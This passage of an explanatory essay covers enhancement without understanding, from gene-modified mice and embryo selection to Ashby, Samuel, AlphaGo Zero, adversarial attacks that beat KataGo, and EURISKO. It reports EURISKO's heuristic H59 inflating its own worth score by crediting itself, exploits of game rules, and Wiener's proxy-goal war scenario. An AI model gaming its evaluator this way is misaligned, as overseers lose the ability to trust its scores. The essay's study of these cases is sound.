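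Afterwards the ordinary mice did as well as the engineered mice on the fear tests. On object recognition they matched engineered mice from bare cages, though engineered mice that had also used the box did better. Flinn reports that NR2B in the ordinary mice had risen by 250%. A box of toys therefore gave ordinary mice much of the benefit of the new gene, and providing one required no knowledge of NR2B. The experiment did not test whether the toys also made the mice more prone to lasting pain.

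### Why evolution has not already done it

Bostrom and Sandberg (2008), in *The Wisdom of Nature*, propose a way to look for hidden drawbacks before changing the human body. They ask why, if the change would be such an improvement, we have not already evolved that way. Natural selection has acted on small changes for a very long time, so an easy improvement that has not evolved needs an explanation. They accept three kinds of explanation.

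Sometimes the tradeoffs have changed. The brain makes up about 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of its energy. When food was scarce, a brain that used more could have led to starvation. If a drug now gave people more mental energy and its only downside was that they burned more calories, many would gladly take it. They are warier of drugs that keep people awake, because sleep does more than save energy, and nobody fully understands what else it does.

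People sometimes want something that natural selection does not favour. Contraception, for example, lets them have sex without having children, so it is unsurprising that humans did not evolve a convenient way to switch off their fertility.

And sometimes natural selection could not get there, or has not had time. An appendix can become infected and kill its owner, but a smaller appendix is *more* likely to become infected, so selection cannot shrink it away gradually. A surgeon can remove it in one go. Even a useful mutation may take a very long time to spread. If it makes its carriers' genes 0.1% more successful each generation, the ratio of new copies to old ones grows by a factor of 1.001. To go from one copy in ten thousand to half of all copies takes

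ln(9,999) / ln(1.001) ≈ 9,200 generations,

or about 230,000 years for humans.

None of these explanations obviously works for the mice. They already had the gene and used it heavily when young, so evolving to keep using it would presumably not have been hard. That suggests a drawback. Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe (2021), in *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge*, an update of the earlier paper, mention the Doogie mice in a note for this reason, and suggest that greater sensitivity to pain would probably have been a disadvantage in the wild. That is plausible, but nobody has shown that pain is why adult mice make less NR2B. Asking the question would have given the engineers a reason to look for a drawback, but no indication of where to look.

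Powell and Buchanan objected in 2011 that the method assumes evolution has made us close to optimal. Bostrom and colleagues reply that it looks for the ways evolution has fallen short, and that anyone who overrates evolution will merely reject some changes that would have been safe. This is a good reply, but the method can also approve an unsafe change, because a plausible story about the Stone Age is easy to invent and hard to check. Even a true story may be incomplete, since there may be two reasons a change didn't evolve, and we may have found only the harmless one.

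Bostrom and Sandberg think it is acceptable to make a change without understanding it if people have already used the intervention many times with good results, or if it has worked in a closely similar system, such as an animal. Without such evidence, they recommend great caution and watching for subtle side effects. They also want clinical trials whatever the answer to the evolutionary question. The Doogie mice looked like good evidence for raising NR2B in people until 2001, which shows how much evidence from animals depends on what researchers test.

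### Choosing embryos by score

Some parents already try to improve their children without knowing how the improvement works. A polygenic score predicts a trait by adding up the small statistical effects of many genetic variants. Researchers estimate those effects by comparing the DNA of many people, without needing to know what any variant does. A couple using IVF can have a company score their embryos and then choose the one with the highest score for implantation.

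The best recent figure for intelligence comes from a company that sells this service, Herasight. Kirkegaard, in *a new polygenic score for intelligence*, who strongly favours embryo selection, reports that its score explains 16% of the variation in cognitive ability in UK Biobank, a large British research database. That corresponds to a correlation of 0.4, which gives a rough estimate of the gain over picking an embryo at random:

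expected gain = i × 0.4 × 15 × √½

Here 15 is the standard deviation of IQ. The √½ is there because the score's variance among one couple's embryos is only about half its variance in the population. *i* is how many standard deviations the best of several random draws is above the average, about 1.16 for five embryos and 1.54 for ten. The gain is then about 5 IQ points with five embryos and 6.5 with ten.

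These figures are probably too high. They are based on the assumptions that the score predicts differences between siblings as well as differences between strangers, and that the chosen embryo results in a birth. Even so, scores have improved. In *Embryo selection*, Gwern estimated a gain of about 3 points from ten embryos with the best score of 2016, and an upper limit of 9 for scores based on common variants. With 84% of the variation still unexplained, the chosen child could easily turn out less clever than a rejected embryo would have been.

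How much embryo selection lowers disease risk depends on how parents choose. The Infinitesimal's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* reviews work from 2021 which found that avoiding the riskiest embryos lowers the risk of a disease by less than 10%. Choosing the embryo with the lowest risk can cut it by nearly half for some diseases, though for a disease that affects one person in a hundred, this only lowers the risk to about one in two hundred. Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* reports Herasight's claim that most customers gain one to four years of healthy life. When the blog's author tried the company's index on twenty embryos, the best gained 1.66 years.

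Parents who select for intelligence may also change other traits in their children, because many genetic variants affect several traits, which geneticists call pleiotropy. One variant of the gene for apolipoprotein E, for example, raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease but seems to protect children against diarrhoea. For intelligence, the evidence so far is mostly encouraging. RiotIQ's *Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive Ability*, an enthusiastic summary of a Herasight study, reports that variants which raise the cognitive score generally go with fewer mental health diagnoses. Herasight has an obvious interest in that result, and the study can detect links only to traits that someone recorded, just as a database of memory scores would not have revealed the mice's pain.

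Unlike the engineered mice, any embryo the parents choose is one they could have had by chance, and its variants already occur in living people. A single round of selection is therefore unlikely to cause a large hidden harm. But if people selected for the same score over many generations, their descendants might carry more high-scoring variants than anyone alive today. Studies of today's population would then be a poor guide to what else had changed.

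### Restraint, or trial and correction

Critics of enhancement often start from how little we understand. Bostrom and Sandberg ultimately disagree with these critics but give their argument considerable weight. Even repairing the body is hard. Medicine may have done more harm than good until about 1900, and Bostrom and Sandberg cite estimates that medical treatment causes 2 to 4% of deaths in the United States. Health authorities have recommended drugs and diets based on large trials and later found that they were harmful. If doctors make such mistakes when trying to return a sick person to normal, which is at least a known target, people who try to go beyond normal on weaker evidence should expect to make more.

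Defenders draw the opposite lesson from the same history. Doctors rarely understood the body well, but medicine improved because people tried things, noticed the failures and stopped. Waiting for a full account of how the body works would have prevented that progress, since we still don't have one. The mice support this view to some extent, because researchers discovered the problem with pain by testing for it, without understanding the whole mouse brain.

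But doctors had been trying treatments for centuries before 1900, and by the critics' own figures they did not reliably improve. The change came largely when people began to compare treated patients with untreated ones and count the results. Trial and correction works when someone measures the harm and can still do something about it, so the dispute should be about whether a particular enhancement meets those conditions. This makes embryo selection a harder case than its modest effects suggest. A critic in Live Science (2026) points out that there is no agreed standard for how accurate a polygenic score must be, and that companies have little obligation to disclose the studies behind their services. Ishii (2026), in *Precautions for polygenic embryo selection*, presents regulators with a choice between prohibition and cautious use.

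Cautious use would at least produce evidence, but slowly. Someone who dislikes a stimulant's effects can stop taking it, but parents who choose an embryo for its predicted long life will probably be dead before anyone can check the prediction.

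## Game programs that outplay their designers

A chess program's choices can be judged as soon as the game ends, whereas parents who choose an embryo may wait a lifetime to learn whether they chose well. Games are therefore a good way to test whether a machine can surpass its designer, and the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby used chess for this purpose in 1952.

### Ashby's question

The idea that a program could beat its designer was already familiar. Scientific American's *To Beat a Computer at Chess, Prevent It from Learning* (1950) describes a chess program that might well defeat its designer, who could then respond by weakening it. A program can win just by calculating faster, but Ashby asked whether a chess machine could form better judgments than its designer could supply.

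If the designer wrongly believes that a knight is worth more than a rook and writes this into the program, the program will repeat his mistake in every game. Ashby proposed letting the machine form its own judgments, through the same kind of loop that Turing had described for his child machine. A random source generates changes to how the machine plays, including some the designer would reject, and the machine keeps those that win more games.

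Sooner or later the chess machine's random source produces a valuation that ranks rooks above knights. The designer would have rejected it, but the machine uses it without his approval and starts to win. The random source contains no knowledge of chess, so the improvement must come from the wins and losses. *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius*, a chapter of Ashby's papers, includes an editors' summary of his conclusion that the true designer of such a machine is its builder together with the environment it learns from.

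Turing's experimenter judged the child machine himself, but in Ashby's version the rules of chess determine who won, so a designer with poor judgment can't spoil the selection.

One objection to improving a chess program by testing random changes is that it would take far too long. Suppose a change raises the chance of winning from 50% to 52%. Over *n* games, luck typically shifts the percentage of wins by about 50/√n points. After 2,500 games that is one point, so the improvement is still only twice as large as the typical effect of luck. And most random changes make the program worse.

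### Selecting more than the designer selected

Ashby took up the question of time in a 1956 essay, *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier*. He began with the claim that a machine can select only what its designer made it select, and so can do no more than its designer can. Ashby thought medieval engineers must have said something similar about strength, that no machine worked by a man could give out more work than he put in. Yet a stoker shovelling coal into a furnace can drive a whole factory without breaking the law of conservation of energy, because he uses his own small power to release the much larger power in the coal.

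Ashby wanted to do the same with selection, which he thought was the hard part of solving any problem. Producing possible answers is easy. For example, the equation cos²x + sin²x = 1 has 13 symbols, and if each could be any of 50 letters and signs, there are 50¹³, or about 2⁷³, possible strings. Ashby calculated that if you read the left and right turns of colliding air molecules as a code, every cubic centimetre of air produces this equation more than a hundred thousand times a second. But the air produces cos²x + sin²x = 2 just as often, while a mathematician writes down only the true equation.

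We can measure selection in bits. Choosing one option from *N* equally likely ones takes log₂ N bits. In Ashby's example, he needs a plumber and knows only two, Brown and Green. He picks Green, which takes one bit. His secretary then finds Green's number among the 50,000 in the telephone directory, so his one-bit choice leads to a selection of log₂ 50,000 ≈ 15.6 bits.

The other 14.6 bits came from the directory, which neither Ashby nor his secretary wrote. If the directory has the wrong number for Green, the secretary will select it just as precisely. So a selection amplifier can exceed its designer's knowledge, but it needs a source of information about which selection is right, and it passes on that source's errors.

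Ashby had already built a small machine of this kind, the Homeostat. It had four connected boxes, each with a needle. Whenever the needles were not stable at their central positions, the machine kept changing the settings in the boxes until the needles settled. Ashby supplied about 300,000 combinations of settings from a table of random numbers without knowing which ones would work, and the machine found one that did.

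He did decide when it should stop. That choice matters more in the larger machine he imagined, which would search for a way to organise society. He suggested that it stop when unemployment was below 100,000, violent crimes were below ten a week and every family had more than £500 a year. A police state that jailed people on suspicion might satisfy all three conditions, and the machine would stop there because he had specified no others. Amplification makes the search more powerful, but the designer still specifies what the machine searches for.

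Ashby tried to use chess to show how long a search could take, but he miscalculated. He imagined ten men on each side with about six moves each, and counted 6¹⁰ possibilities at every step. At a million possibilities a second, looking two moves ahead for both players would then take nearly a billion billion years. But 6¹⁰ is the number of ways all ten men could move at once. Only one moves per turn, so a player has about 60 options. Four turns give 60⁴, or about 13 million sequences, which the machine could search in 13 seconds. The search does become impractical a little further ahead, since ten turns would take about 19,000 years.

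A lock illustrates his main reply to the objection. Suppose it has 1,000 dials, each numbered from 1 to 100. If the lock gives no sign until every dial is right, a thief may have to try all 100¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations. That number is a 1 followed by 2,000 zeros, and using a machine a trillion times faster would remove only twelve of the zeros. But if each dial clicks when it reaches its correct number, the thief needs at most 100 × 1,000 = 100,000 trials, which would take a little over a day at one per second.

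Real problems fall between these two locks. Ashby thought that many social and economic problems were partly separable, like the lock that clicks. He also expected that small changes in nature would usually have small effects, which helps a searcher tell which direction to try. But moving a rook one square can transform a chess position, so he warned that chess might be a misleading test for a mechanical brain.

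Gradient descent makes training a game-playing program more like opening a combination lock that clicks when each dial is set correctly. A small change to one number in a neural network changes its judgments only slightly, even in a game where a single move can decide the outcome. Gradient descent also calculates which way to adjust each number. This is less informative than a click, because the best setting for one number depends on the others.

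### Wiener and Samuel

By 1960 a checkers program at IBM had outplayed the man who wrote it, and the two sides disagreed about what this meant. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), the mathematician Norbert Wiener cited the program as evidence that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers". The program scored positions by adding up weighted factors, such as the value of the pieces and how freely they could move. From time to time it stopped playing and used past games to calculate which weights best fitted the games that were won. After some hours of this, it was clearly better than its programmer.

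The programmer, Arthur Samuel, disagreed. In a reply abridged in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He argued that any intentions a machine seems to have are its programmer's, or follow from them by rules the programmer specified.

As a claim about skill, the idea that nothing comes out of a program that was not put in is either false or too weak to matter. Samuel could not put in the winning weights because he didn't know them, so he put in a method for finding them. If "put in" covers everything a method can find, the claim is true, but it doesn't limit how well the program can play. Lovelace had already accepted that a machine could find whatever its method leads to.

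Samuel's claim about intentions is stronger. No amount of practice would have given his program any goal other than winning. Wiener did not dispute this, and his warning depends on it. He imagined a learning machine that directs a war and trains on war games. If the games' rules for victory differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points while the country is destroyed. Every step would follow from the programmer's rules, so Samuel could still trace all the machine's intentions back to a human. But that human never wanted the result, and Wiener thought the machine might act too fast for anyone to stop it.

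Commenting on an older paper of Wiener's, Samuel (1981) called Wiener's later worry about automation an "almost paranoid obsession" and thought events had shown it to be largely unjustified. But he also observed that people mainly used computers to store and process information, and twenty years of doing that safely is weak evidence about whether a machine could safely run a war.

Wiener also described two limits of the checkers program. It could consider only factors from a fixed list, so it could discover that mobility mattered more than its programmer thought, but it couldn't discover a factor missing from the list. It also played clumsily at the end of the game because it used the same strategy throughout, and an almost empty board needs a different one. According to the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*, Samuel's work still gave the false impression that checkers was solved,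 and researchers largely neglected the game for more than 25 years.

### Learning Go without human games

Programs that learn without a list of factors came much later. In March 2016, AlphaGo, a program made by the company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one at Go. In this game, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid. A player captures stones by surrounding them, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. AlphaGo had first learned to imitate the moves of human experts.

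The next version, AlphaGo Zero, had no experts to imitate. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), list the knowledge of the game that they built in:

- the rules, which determine the legal moves, the end of the game and the score;
- the shape of the board;
- the fact that turning or reflecting the board makes no difference, and that the rules are nearly the same for both colours.

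They also supplied a type of neural network that had worked well for recognising images, a procedure for searching ahead, and a training method, but no human games or hints about good play. Earlier programs had all followed a standard rule against filling in the empty points that keep one's own stones safe. AlphaGo Zero was allowed to fill them, and had to learn when not to.

It learned by playing against itself. For each position the network produces a probability *p* for every move and an estimate *v* of the result, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. The search procedure then explores 1,600 possible continuations, concentrating on moves that look promising or that it has rarely tried. This gives a new set of probabilities, π, which usually favours stronger moves than *p* did. The program plays a move according to π and repeats the process until the game is over. The rules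 then give the true result *z*, which is +1 or −1. Gradient descent adjusts the network to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ π log p,

where the sum covers all the moves, plus a small penalty that discourages overfitting. The term (z − v)² is large if the network misjudged who would win. If it estimated 0.8 for a player who went on to lose, for example, the term is (−1 − 0.8)² = 3.24. The other term is large if the network gave a low probability to moves that the search preferred.

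So the network learns to choose, without searching, moves that previously took a search to find. The next search uses this better network and finds even better moves, which the network then learns from. This meets the definition of recursive self-improvement, at least within Go, because each version plays the games from which the next one learns.

The program has both of Ashby's ingredients. Silver and colleagues added random noise at the start of each search so that the program might try any move, however bad it looked. They also tested each new version in 400 games against the best so far, and adopted it only if it won more than 55%. If the two were equally strong, the new one would pass that mark by luck only about 2% of the time.

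The first run took three days and 4.9 million games. After 36 hours AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, which DeepMind had trained for several months. After 72 hours it beat that version 100–0, running on 4 specialised chips while its opponent used 48. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero trained for 40 days on 29 million games and then beat AlphaGo Master 89–11. AlphaGo Master had nearly the same design but had also learned from human games, and it had beaten top professionals 60–0 online.

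Learning from human examples may even have limited the earlier programs. Silver and colleagues trained a second network of the same design to predict the moves of human experts. It predicted them better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day of training.

During training, AlphaGo Zero rediscovered corner openings that professionals had developed over centuries, and later tended to play previously unknown variations instead. It learned about ladders only late in training, although human beginners learn about them almost at once. A ladder is a chase in which one player repeatedly threatens the other's stones, sometimes across the whole board.

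Google DeepMind (2017) announced that AlphaGo Zero's technique was "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge". That is fair for knowledge of Go. Nobody specified the program's new openings, so the premise that a design contains only what its designers understood fails here too. But the program depended heavily on what people knew about neural networks. When Silver and colleagues trained different networks on the same games, a newer type of network raised the program's rating by over 600 points on the Elo scale, which measures playing strength. Using one network to predict both moves and results added about another 600. A player with a 600-point lead wins about 97% of games. AlphaGo Zero could adjust the numbers in its network, but it had no way to discover a better type of network or switch to one.

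Ashby said the environment supplies what the designer lacks, but AlphaGo Zero's environment consisted of the rules of Go and copies of itself. Everything it learned about good play was already implied by the rules, as 81 was implied by Turing's puzzle. Rules and self-play are enough for Go, but they would not be enough for a machine that needed some fact about people.

### Teaching the discoveries to people

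A designer can sometimes learn from a machine what it has discovered. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero, taught itself chess the way AlphaGo Zero had taught itself Go. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to find ideas in AlphaZero that human players lack and teach them to four of the world's best grandmasters.

Researchers looked for simple patterns in the internal activity of AlphaZero's network that corresponded to plans, or purposeful sequences of moves. They kept a pattern only if it contained something present in AlphaZero's games but missing from human ones, and if another program could learn it from examples. Then they chose chess positions that illustrated each idea.

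In one such position, most players would capture on the side of the board where the fighting is. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back to regroup its pieces on the other side. After studying AlphaZero's moves in positions like this, all four grandmasters were better at finding the moves it would choose. Schut and colleagues think that people decide too early which principles matter in a position, whereas AlphaZero combines them more freely.

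Four players is a small sample, and the test measured the grandmasters' agreement with AlphaZero, not whether they won more games. The study also doesn't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn, since the researchers had already thrown out whatever another program could not learn. But it does show that a designer's ignorance need not be permanent, even when the designer is one of the best players alive.

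### The ring and the gift

KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public, also learned mainly by playing itself. People had used it since 2019, and professionals studied their games with it. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program to beat it. Their method was much like KataGo's, except that the new program practised against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own side of each game. This let it specialise in exploiting KataGo's mistakes.

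The first attacker the researchers trained won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, by getting it to end the game too early. The attacker left a few stones scattered in KataGo's territory. Human players would normally agree that such stones were doomed and remove them before counting. KataGo had trained under computer rules that count whatever is on the board, so it got no points for that territory and lost. The researchers then barred KataGo from passing while passing could still affect the result, and this attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

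So they trained another attacker, with about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. This one gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically rates its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture. The attacker won all 1,048 games when KataGo played without search. It still won 36 of 50 games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which takes more than an hour on a good home computer.

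The attacker plays Go so badly that it loses to amateurs, but a person can learn its trick. One of the researchers, an expert player, studied its games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo program online more than 90% of the time without a computer's help. He won even after giving the program nine free stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat anyone. Others have used the trick against several more of the best Go programs.

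KataGo's scoring rules recorded every loss correctly, so training would have corrected the weakness if it had come up often enough. But KataGo trained by playing against itself, and neither side tried to set this trap, so neither had much chance to learn to avoid it. The sorting program described earlier could lose its warning for a similar reason.

AlphaGo Zero's test against its own predecessor would not reveal such a weakness either. KataGo beats professionals, the attacker beats KataGo, and amateurs beat the attacker, so a new version can beat the old one every time and still lose to a player much weaker than both.

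KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions with the ring. By May 2023 the original attacker could no longer win. Wang and colleagues gave it about 50% more training, and it won 47% of games with a slightly different ring. The developers added more positions, including some that online players had found. In *Beyond the Board*, the researchers report that a newly trained attacker still beat the December 2023 version in 65% of games. Another attacker beat the same version without using a ring. The 2024 version of *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* describes KataGo repeatedly giving the attacker two stones.

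| KataGo version | Attack | Positions KataGo examined per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, before the repair | ring | 4,096 | 97% |
| 2022, before the repair | ring | 10,000,000 | 72% |
| May 2023 | original ring attack | 32 | 0 of 50 games |
| May 2023 | ring, after more training | 4,096 | 47% |
| May 2023 | ring, after more training | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| December 2023 | new ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
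| December 2023 | new ring attack | 65,536 | 27% |
| December 2023 | gift | 512 | 91% |

The 47% and 65% figures come from different attackers, so the rise doesn't mean that the extra practice made KataGo worse. The table shows that more search helps but doesn't solve the problem. Wang and colleagues also found that beating the repaired version took more computing power than before, and they suggest that with much more practice of this kind, beating KataGo might take more computing power than is practical.

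The most recent results are less hopeful. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025) tried three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. They trained KataGo on hand-constructed positions, trained it against one new attacker after another, and changed the type of network. Some of these defences stopped known attacks, but none withstood a new attacker trained against the defended program.

Training against one attacker after another is the most interesting of the three failures, because machines both find and fix the weaknesses, so nobody needs to know what they are. The training worked against old attacks, but there was always another weakness. In theory this needn't go on for ever, since mathematicians have proved that idealised forms of self-play approach a strategy that no opponent can exploit. But Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, and a real program will see almost none of them.

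### Why Go is a favourable case

Self-play was very good at giving a program knowledge and skill that its designers lacked, provided that the program lost games without them. It did much worse with rare situations that neither player had reason to bring about. People could fix any one of these weaknesses after someone had found it, but they couldn't list them all in advance. Self-play also left the learning method and the aim as the designers had set them.

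Tseng and colleagues call Go a favourable domain for making a program robust, because the programs are already so strong and the game is narrow and naturally pits them against an opponent. Go's evaluator is also about as good as an evaluator can be. It is complete because a player who wants only to win cares only about the result, and it is correct because the rules define winning. It also takes little computation, so AlphaGo Zero could play 29 million games.

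The evaluator used to train AlphaGo Zero differed slightly from the one people use. Silver and colleagues trained it with computer scoring because human scoring is not well defined when a game stops before the borders are settled, although they scored its matches by Chinese rules. The attacker that tricked KataGo into ending the game early exploited a difference of this kind, which exists even though Go's rules fit on about a page.

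Ashby's machine for organising society would have none of these advantages. Testing one policy might take a year, so even his modest 100,000 trials would take 100,000 years, and nobody can reset a country after a bad trial. The machine could search much faster in a simulated economy, but somebody would have to make the simulation accurate. Most importantly, people want more from a society than low unemployment, little crime and a minimum income, and no list of rules defines the rest.

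## Programs that rewrite themselves to pass tests

AlphaGo Zero could not change the way it learned, but some programs can edit their own methods. Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, built one called EURISKO in the early 1980s. More than forty years later, the Darwin Gödel Machine did something similar with the help of a language model. Both programs kept changes that did well on tests, so the value of those changes depended on how closely the tests matched what people wanted.

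### Rules that a program can edit

EURISKO was Lenat's response to the limits of AM, a program he had built in 1976 to discover mathematics. AM started with simple ideas about sets and followed 243 heuristics, which are rules of thumb for finding and judging new ideas. One heuristic proposed a new concept whenever some but not all examples of one concept were also examples of another. As Haase (1987) explains in *Discovery Systems*, AM found that some factorisations consist of just a pair of numbers, looked at which numbers factor that way, and arrived at the primes. It then proposed Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes.

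Then AM stopped finding much of interest. Lenat thought it needed new heuristics, or rules of thumb, for the subjects it had reached, such as number theory. He had not supplied any, and nobody can write good ones for a subject the program has yet to discover. The argument from incomplete self-understanding predicts this kind of omission. Lenat designed EURISKO to find the missing heuristics itself.

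Lenat, in *EURISKO* (1983), describes how he stored each heuristic as a record divided into named slots. Among other things, the slots held:

- a quick test of whether the rule might be relevant;
- a slower test of whether it really was;
- the actions to take, sorted by type, such as stating a conjecture or defining a concept;
- a number from 0 to 1,000, called its worth, for how useful the rule had been;
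- the name of the person or heuristic that had created it.

EURISKO stored heuristics in the same format as sets, numbers and spaceships, so a heuristic that could edit the record for a set could also edit the record for a heuristic, including its own.

Lenat describes one such edit. EURISKO had often used a heuristic called H12 successfully, and another of its heuristics was to generalise anything with a good record. H12's quick test required several conditions, joined by AND. EURISKO copied H12 and changed AND to OR in the copy, so that any one condition was enough. The copy passed its quick test much more often but was truly relevant no more often than H12, so EURISKO deleted it.

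EURISKO then wrote several new rules that would each have prevented the mistake. One prohibited replacing AND with OR in a heuristic's conditions, and another prohibited any generalisation of the quick test. Most such rules would be too sweeping, so EURISKO followed each one only some of the time and recorded the results. It eventually kept the first rule and a variant of the second. The program had thus changed how it would change itself in future, which AlphaGo Zero could not do.

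### A fleet worth a trillion credits

EURISKO's best-known success was in a science-fiction war game called Traveller. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) describes the national championship held in San Mateo, California, in July 1981. Each player had a trillion imaginary credits to spend on a fleet and had to consider some fifty factors to design a single ship. The battles required little skill, so the better fleet usually won.

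Lenat entered 146 concepts from the game by hand and gave EURISKO a starting fleet of about twenty large ships, roughly what most other players brought. The program changed the fleet and simulated a battle between the old version and the new one. It listed the differences between winner and loser, wrote several general rules that could explain the result, and checked these rules against records of earlier battles. If more than one rule fit the records, it designed fleets that each followed one rule while breaking the others, and simulated battles between them.

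EURISKO's changes were random at first, but it soon had rules that favoured more ships, smaller ships and thicker armour. It also found a more general rule, that the best choice in this game is usually *nearly* extreme. Its final fleet had 96 ships when the limit was 100. Most were slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons.

In a battle Lenat describes as typical, the opponent's 20 ships sank about 15 of EURISKO's in the first exchange of fire and lost 5. After two exchanges the opponent had 11 ships and EURISKO had 70. After four the opponent had 1 and EURISKO had 46, and the next exchange finished the battle. EURISKO's second opponent did some calculations and resigned without firing a shot. EURISKO won the tournament, though nobody connected with the program had played the game before.

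Some of EURISKO's best designs exploited flaws in the rules. A hit reduced a ship's crew to the next lower power of ten, so a crew of 370 became 100 and a crew of 82 became 10. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so they still had enough crew after the first hit left 100.

Another idea came by accident from a simulated battle in which the losing side's only survivor was a tiny lifeboat that the winners could not hit, however long they tried. EURISKO put a similar ship in the fleet. In the final round of the tournament, Lenat explained to his opponent that if EURISKO were losing, it could leave this ship alone at the front, withdraw the others for repairs, and start the battle again. It could repeat this until it was winning, so the opponent surrendered.

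The organisers changed the rules for 1982 to remove these flaws. EURISKO had to abandon many of its designs, but most of its general rules for the game still held. It won again with a fleet of very fast ships that had no armour.

Every morning, Lenat went through EURISKO's work from the night before, deleted heuristics he thought were invalid, and rewarded those he understood and liked. He gave himself about 60% of the credit for the win and EURISKO 40%, and thought that neither could have won alone. So both Lenat and the simulated battles evaluated the heuristics, and he could notice mistakes that the battles would have taken a long time to expose.

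EURISKO's ignorance also helped, because the aim was to win a game. Other players modeled their fleets on real navies and produced the reasonable designs that the game's designers had expected. EURISKO had no common sense about ships, so it had no reason to avoid a strange design.

The crew trick would have been a disaster for a real navy, since no real crew shrinks to the next power of ten. The game is a proxy, or measurable stand-in, for naval war, and the trick improves results only in the game. Lenat thought that any hundred-page model of the real world was bound to have such gaps. He also pointed out that a program that experiments only in a simulator cannot go beyond the knowledge in the simulator. If the simulator follows Newton's physics, the program may rediscover Newton's laws, but not Einstein's.

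### The heuristic that took credit

One of the first heuristics that EURISKO wrote, H59, soon reached a worth of nearly 999. Lenat was excited, but when he read the rule he couldn't see why it was so good. He watched it run and found that whenever EURISKO made a conjecture with high worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

Worth was also a proxy for what Lenat wanted, which was heuristics that led to good discoveries. A rule's name on the list was normally evidence that it had led to one. H59 put its name there by changing the list, without contributing to the discoveries.

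Lenat found this kind of trick hard to prevent. EURISKO's rules could change any of its code, so they could change any safeguard he put there. He eventually moved a small amount of code to a protected level that the rest of the program could not modify. Zhang and colleagues later recommended the same precaution.

However, an evaluator can measure the wrong thing even when its code is protected. Protecting the code would not have stopped the crew trick, because the simulated battles followed the rules of the game exactly, and EURISKO could exploit those rules without tampering with the battles.

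On another occasion EURISKO wrote a rule that all machine-written heuristics were terrible and that it should delete them. By luck, this rule was one of the first it deleted.

EURISKO was much worse at editing ordinary code than at editing heuristics. Lenat had stored the program's main control loop in a form it could modify, but its changes always caused bugs. It also found that LISP, the language it was written in, has both a fast and a thorough test of equality. Replacing the thorough test with the fast one occasionally improved its code but usually broke it. Lenat compared a large program to an unstable structure of thousands of parts, in which a random change is far more likely to cause an error than an improvement.

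### What the choice of language had contributed

In *Why AM and EURISKO Appear to Work* (1984), Lenat and his colleague John Seely Brown attributed much of the two programs' success to the way the programs represented ideas. Lenat had already explained this in his account of EURISKO.

AM stored each mathematical concept as a short piece of LISP code that tested whether something was an example of it. The test for "a set of sets" checked that something was a set and that each of its members was also a set. AM could generalise this by replacing the word for "set" with the word for "list", which gave a test for lists of lists, another sensible concept. Small changes like this often produced sensible mathematics because LISP's designers had based the language on mathematical ideas. Lenat concluded that AM had really been exploring short pieces of LISP, and wrote that this made its success look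 much more like a fluke.

This also explained why AM stopped. As it built new concepts out of old ones, the definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and a small change to half a page of code rarely produces anything useful.

Heuristics had the same problem from the start. When Lenat first tried to make a program improve them, the results were terrible. Each heuristic had just two main slots, IF and THEN, and some of these held more than a page of code. Over six years he divided the code into more and more specialised slots, until the average piece had shrunk from 60 lines to 3. Small changes then began to produce good heuristics. EURISKO also learned to add slots, about one new kind for every seven heuristics it found.

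So Lenat had given AM an important advantage without knowing it. Anyone who had copied AM's heuristics into a program about chemistry would have left out the part that made them work. The argument from incomplete self-understanding concerns what designers leave out, but designers can also put things in without noticing. This makes it hard to tell how much a self-improving program has achieved by itself.

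Haase, who partly rebuilt AM and EURISKO at MIT, found another reason for AM's decline. A program that builds new ideas out of old ones can continue only if it can build on its own results. AM reached the idea of number with a heuristic that looked for a standard form for things of the same kind. It replaced every item in a list with the letter T, so that all lists of three items became the same list, T T T. Lenat named these lists "Numbers". AM used the heuristic only once, because it could recognise only a few simple kinds of difference between lists, such as a change of order or an added item, and a row of T's had no further structure for it to work on.

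AM had behaved in new and interesting ways, but the computer scientist Tom Dietterich called it a methodological failure because nobody had done the follow-up studies needed to find out what caused its successes and failures. Lenat's explanation is convincing, but he arrived at it by looking back at his own programs. A proper test would have run the same heuristics on several representations and compared the results.

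In *Self-improving AI*, Hall (2007) reports that many people in the field called the idea of a machine that improves itself without limit the "bootstrap fallacy", because every attempt to build one had stalled. He found that programs that learned from experience could learn only within an area fixed in advance, while more general programs had to get their knowledge from programmers.

Hall thought the lesson went too far. Evolution also builds new structures by searching among changes to old ones, and by the same reasoning it should have stopped at single-celled life. He was most persuaded by the example of science. Individual scientists get stuck in their ways of thinking, but the scientific community keeps replacing its basic ideas and shows no sign of reaching a limit. This is a fair reply to the claim that nothing can improve without limit, but it doesn't help a program like AM very much,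 because scientists keep making new observations of the world and AM had only its own definitions.

### Agents that edit their own code

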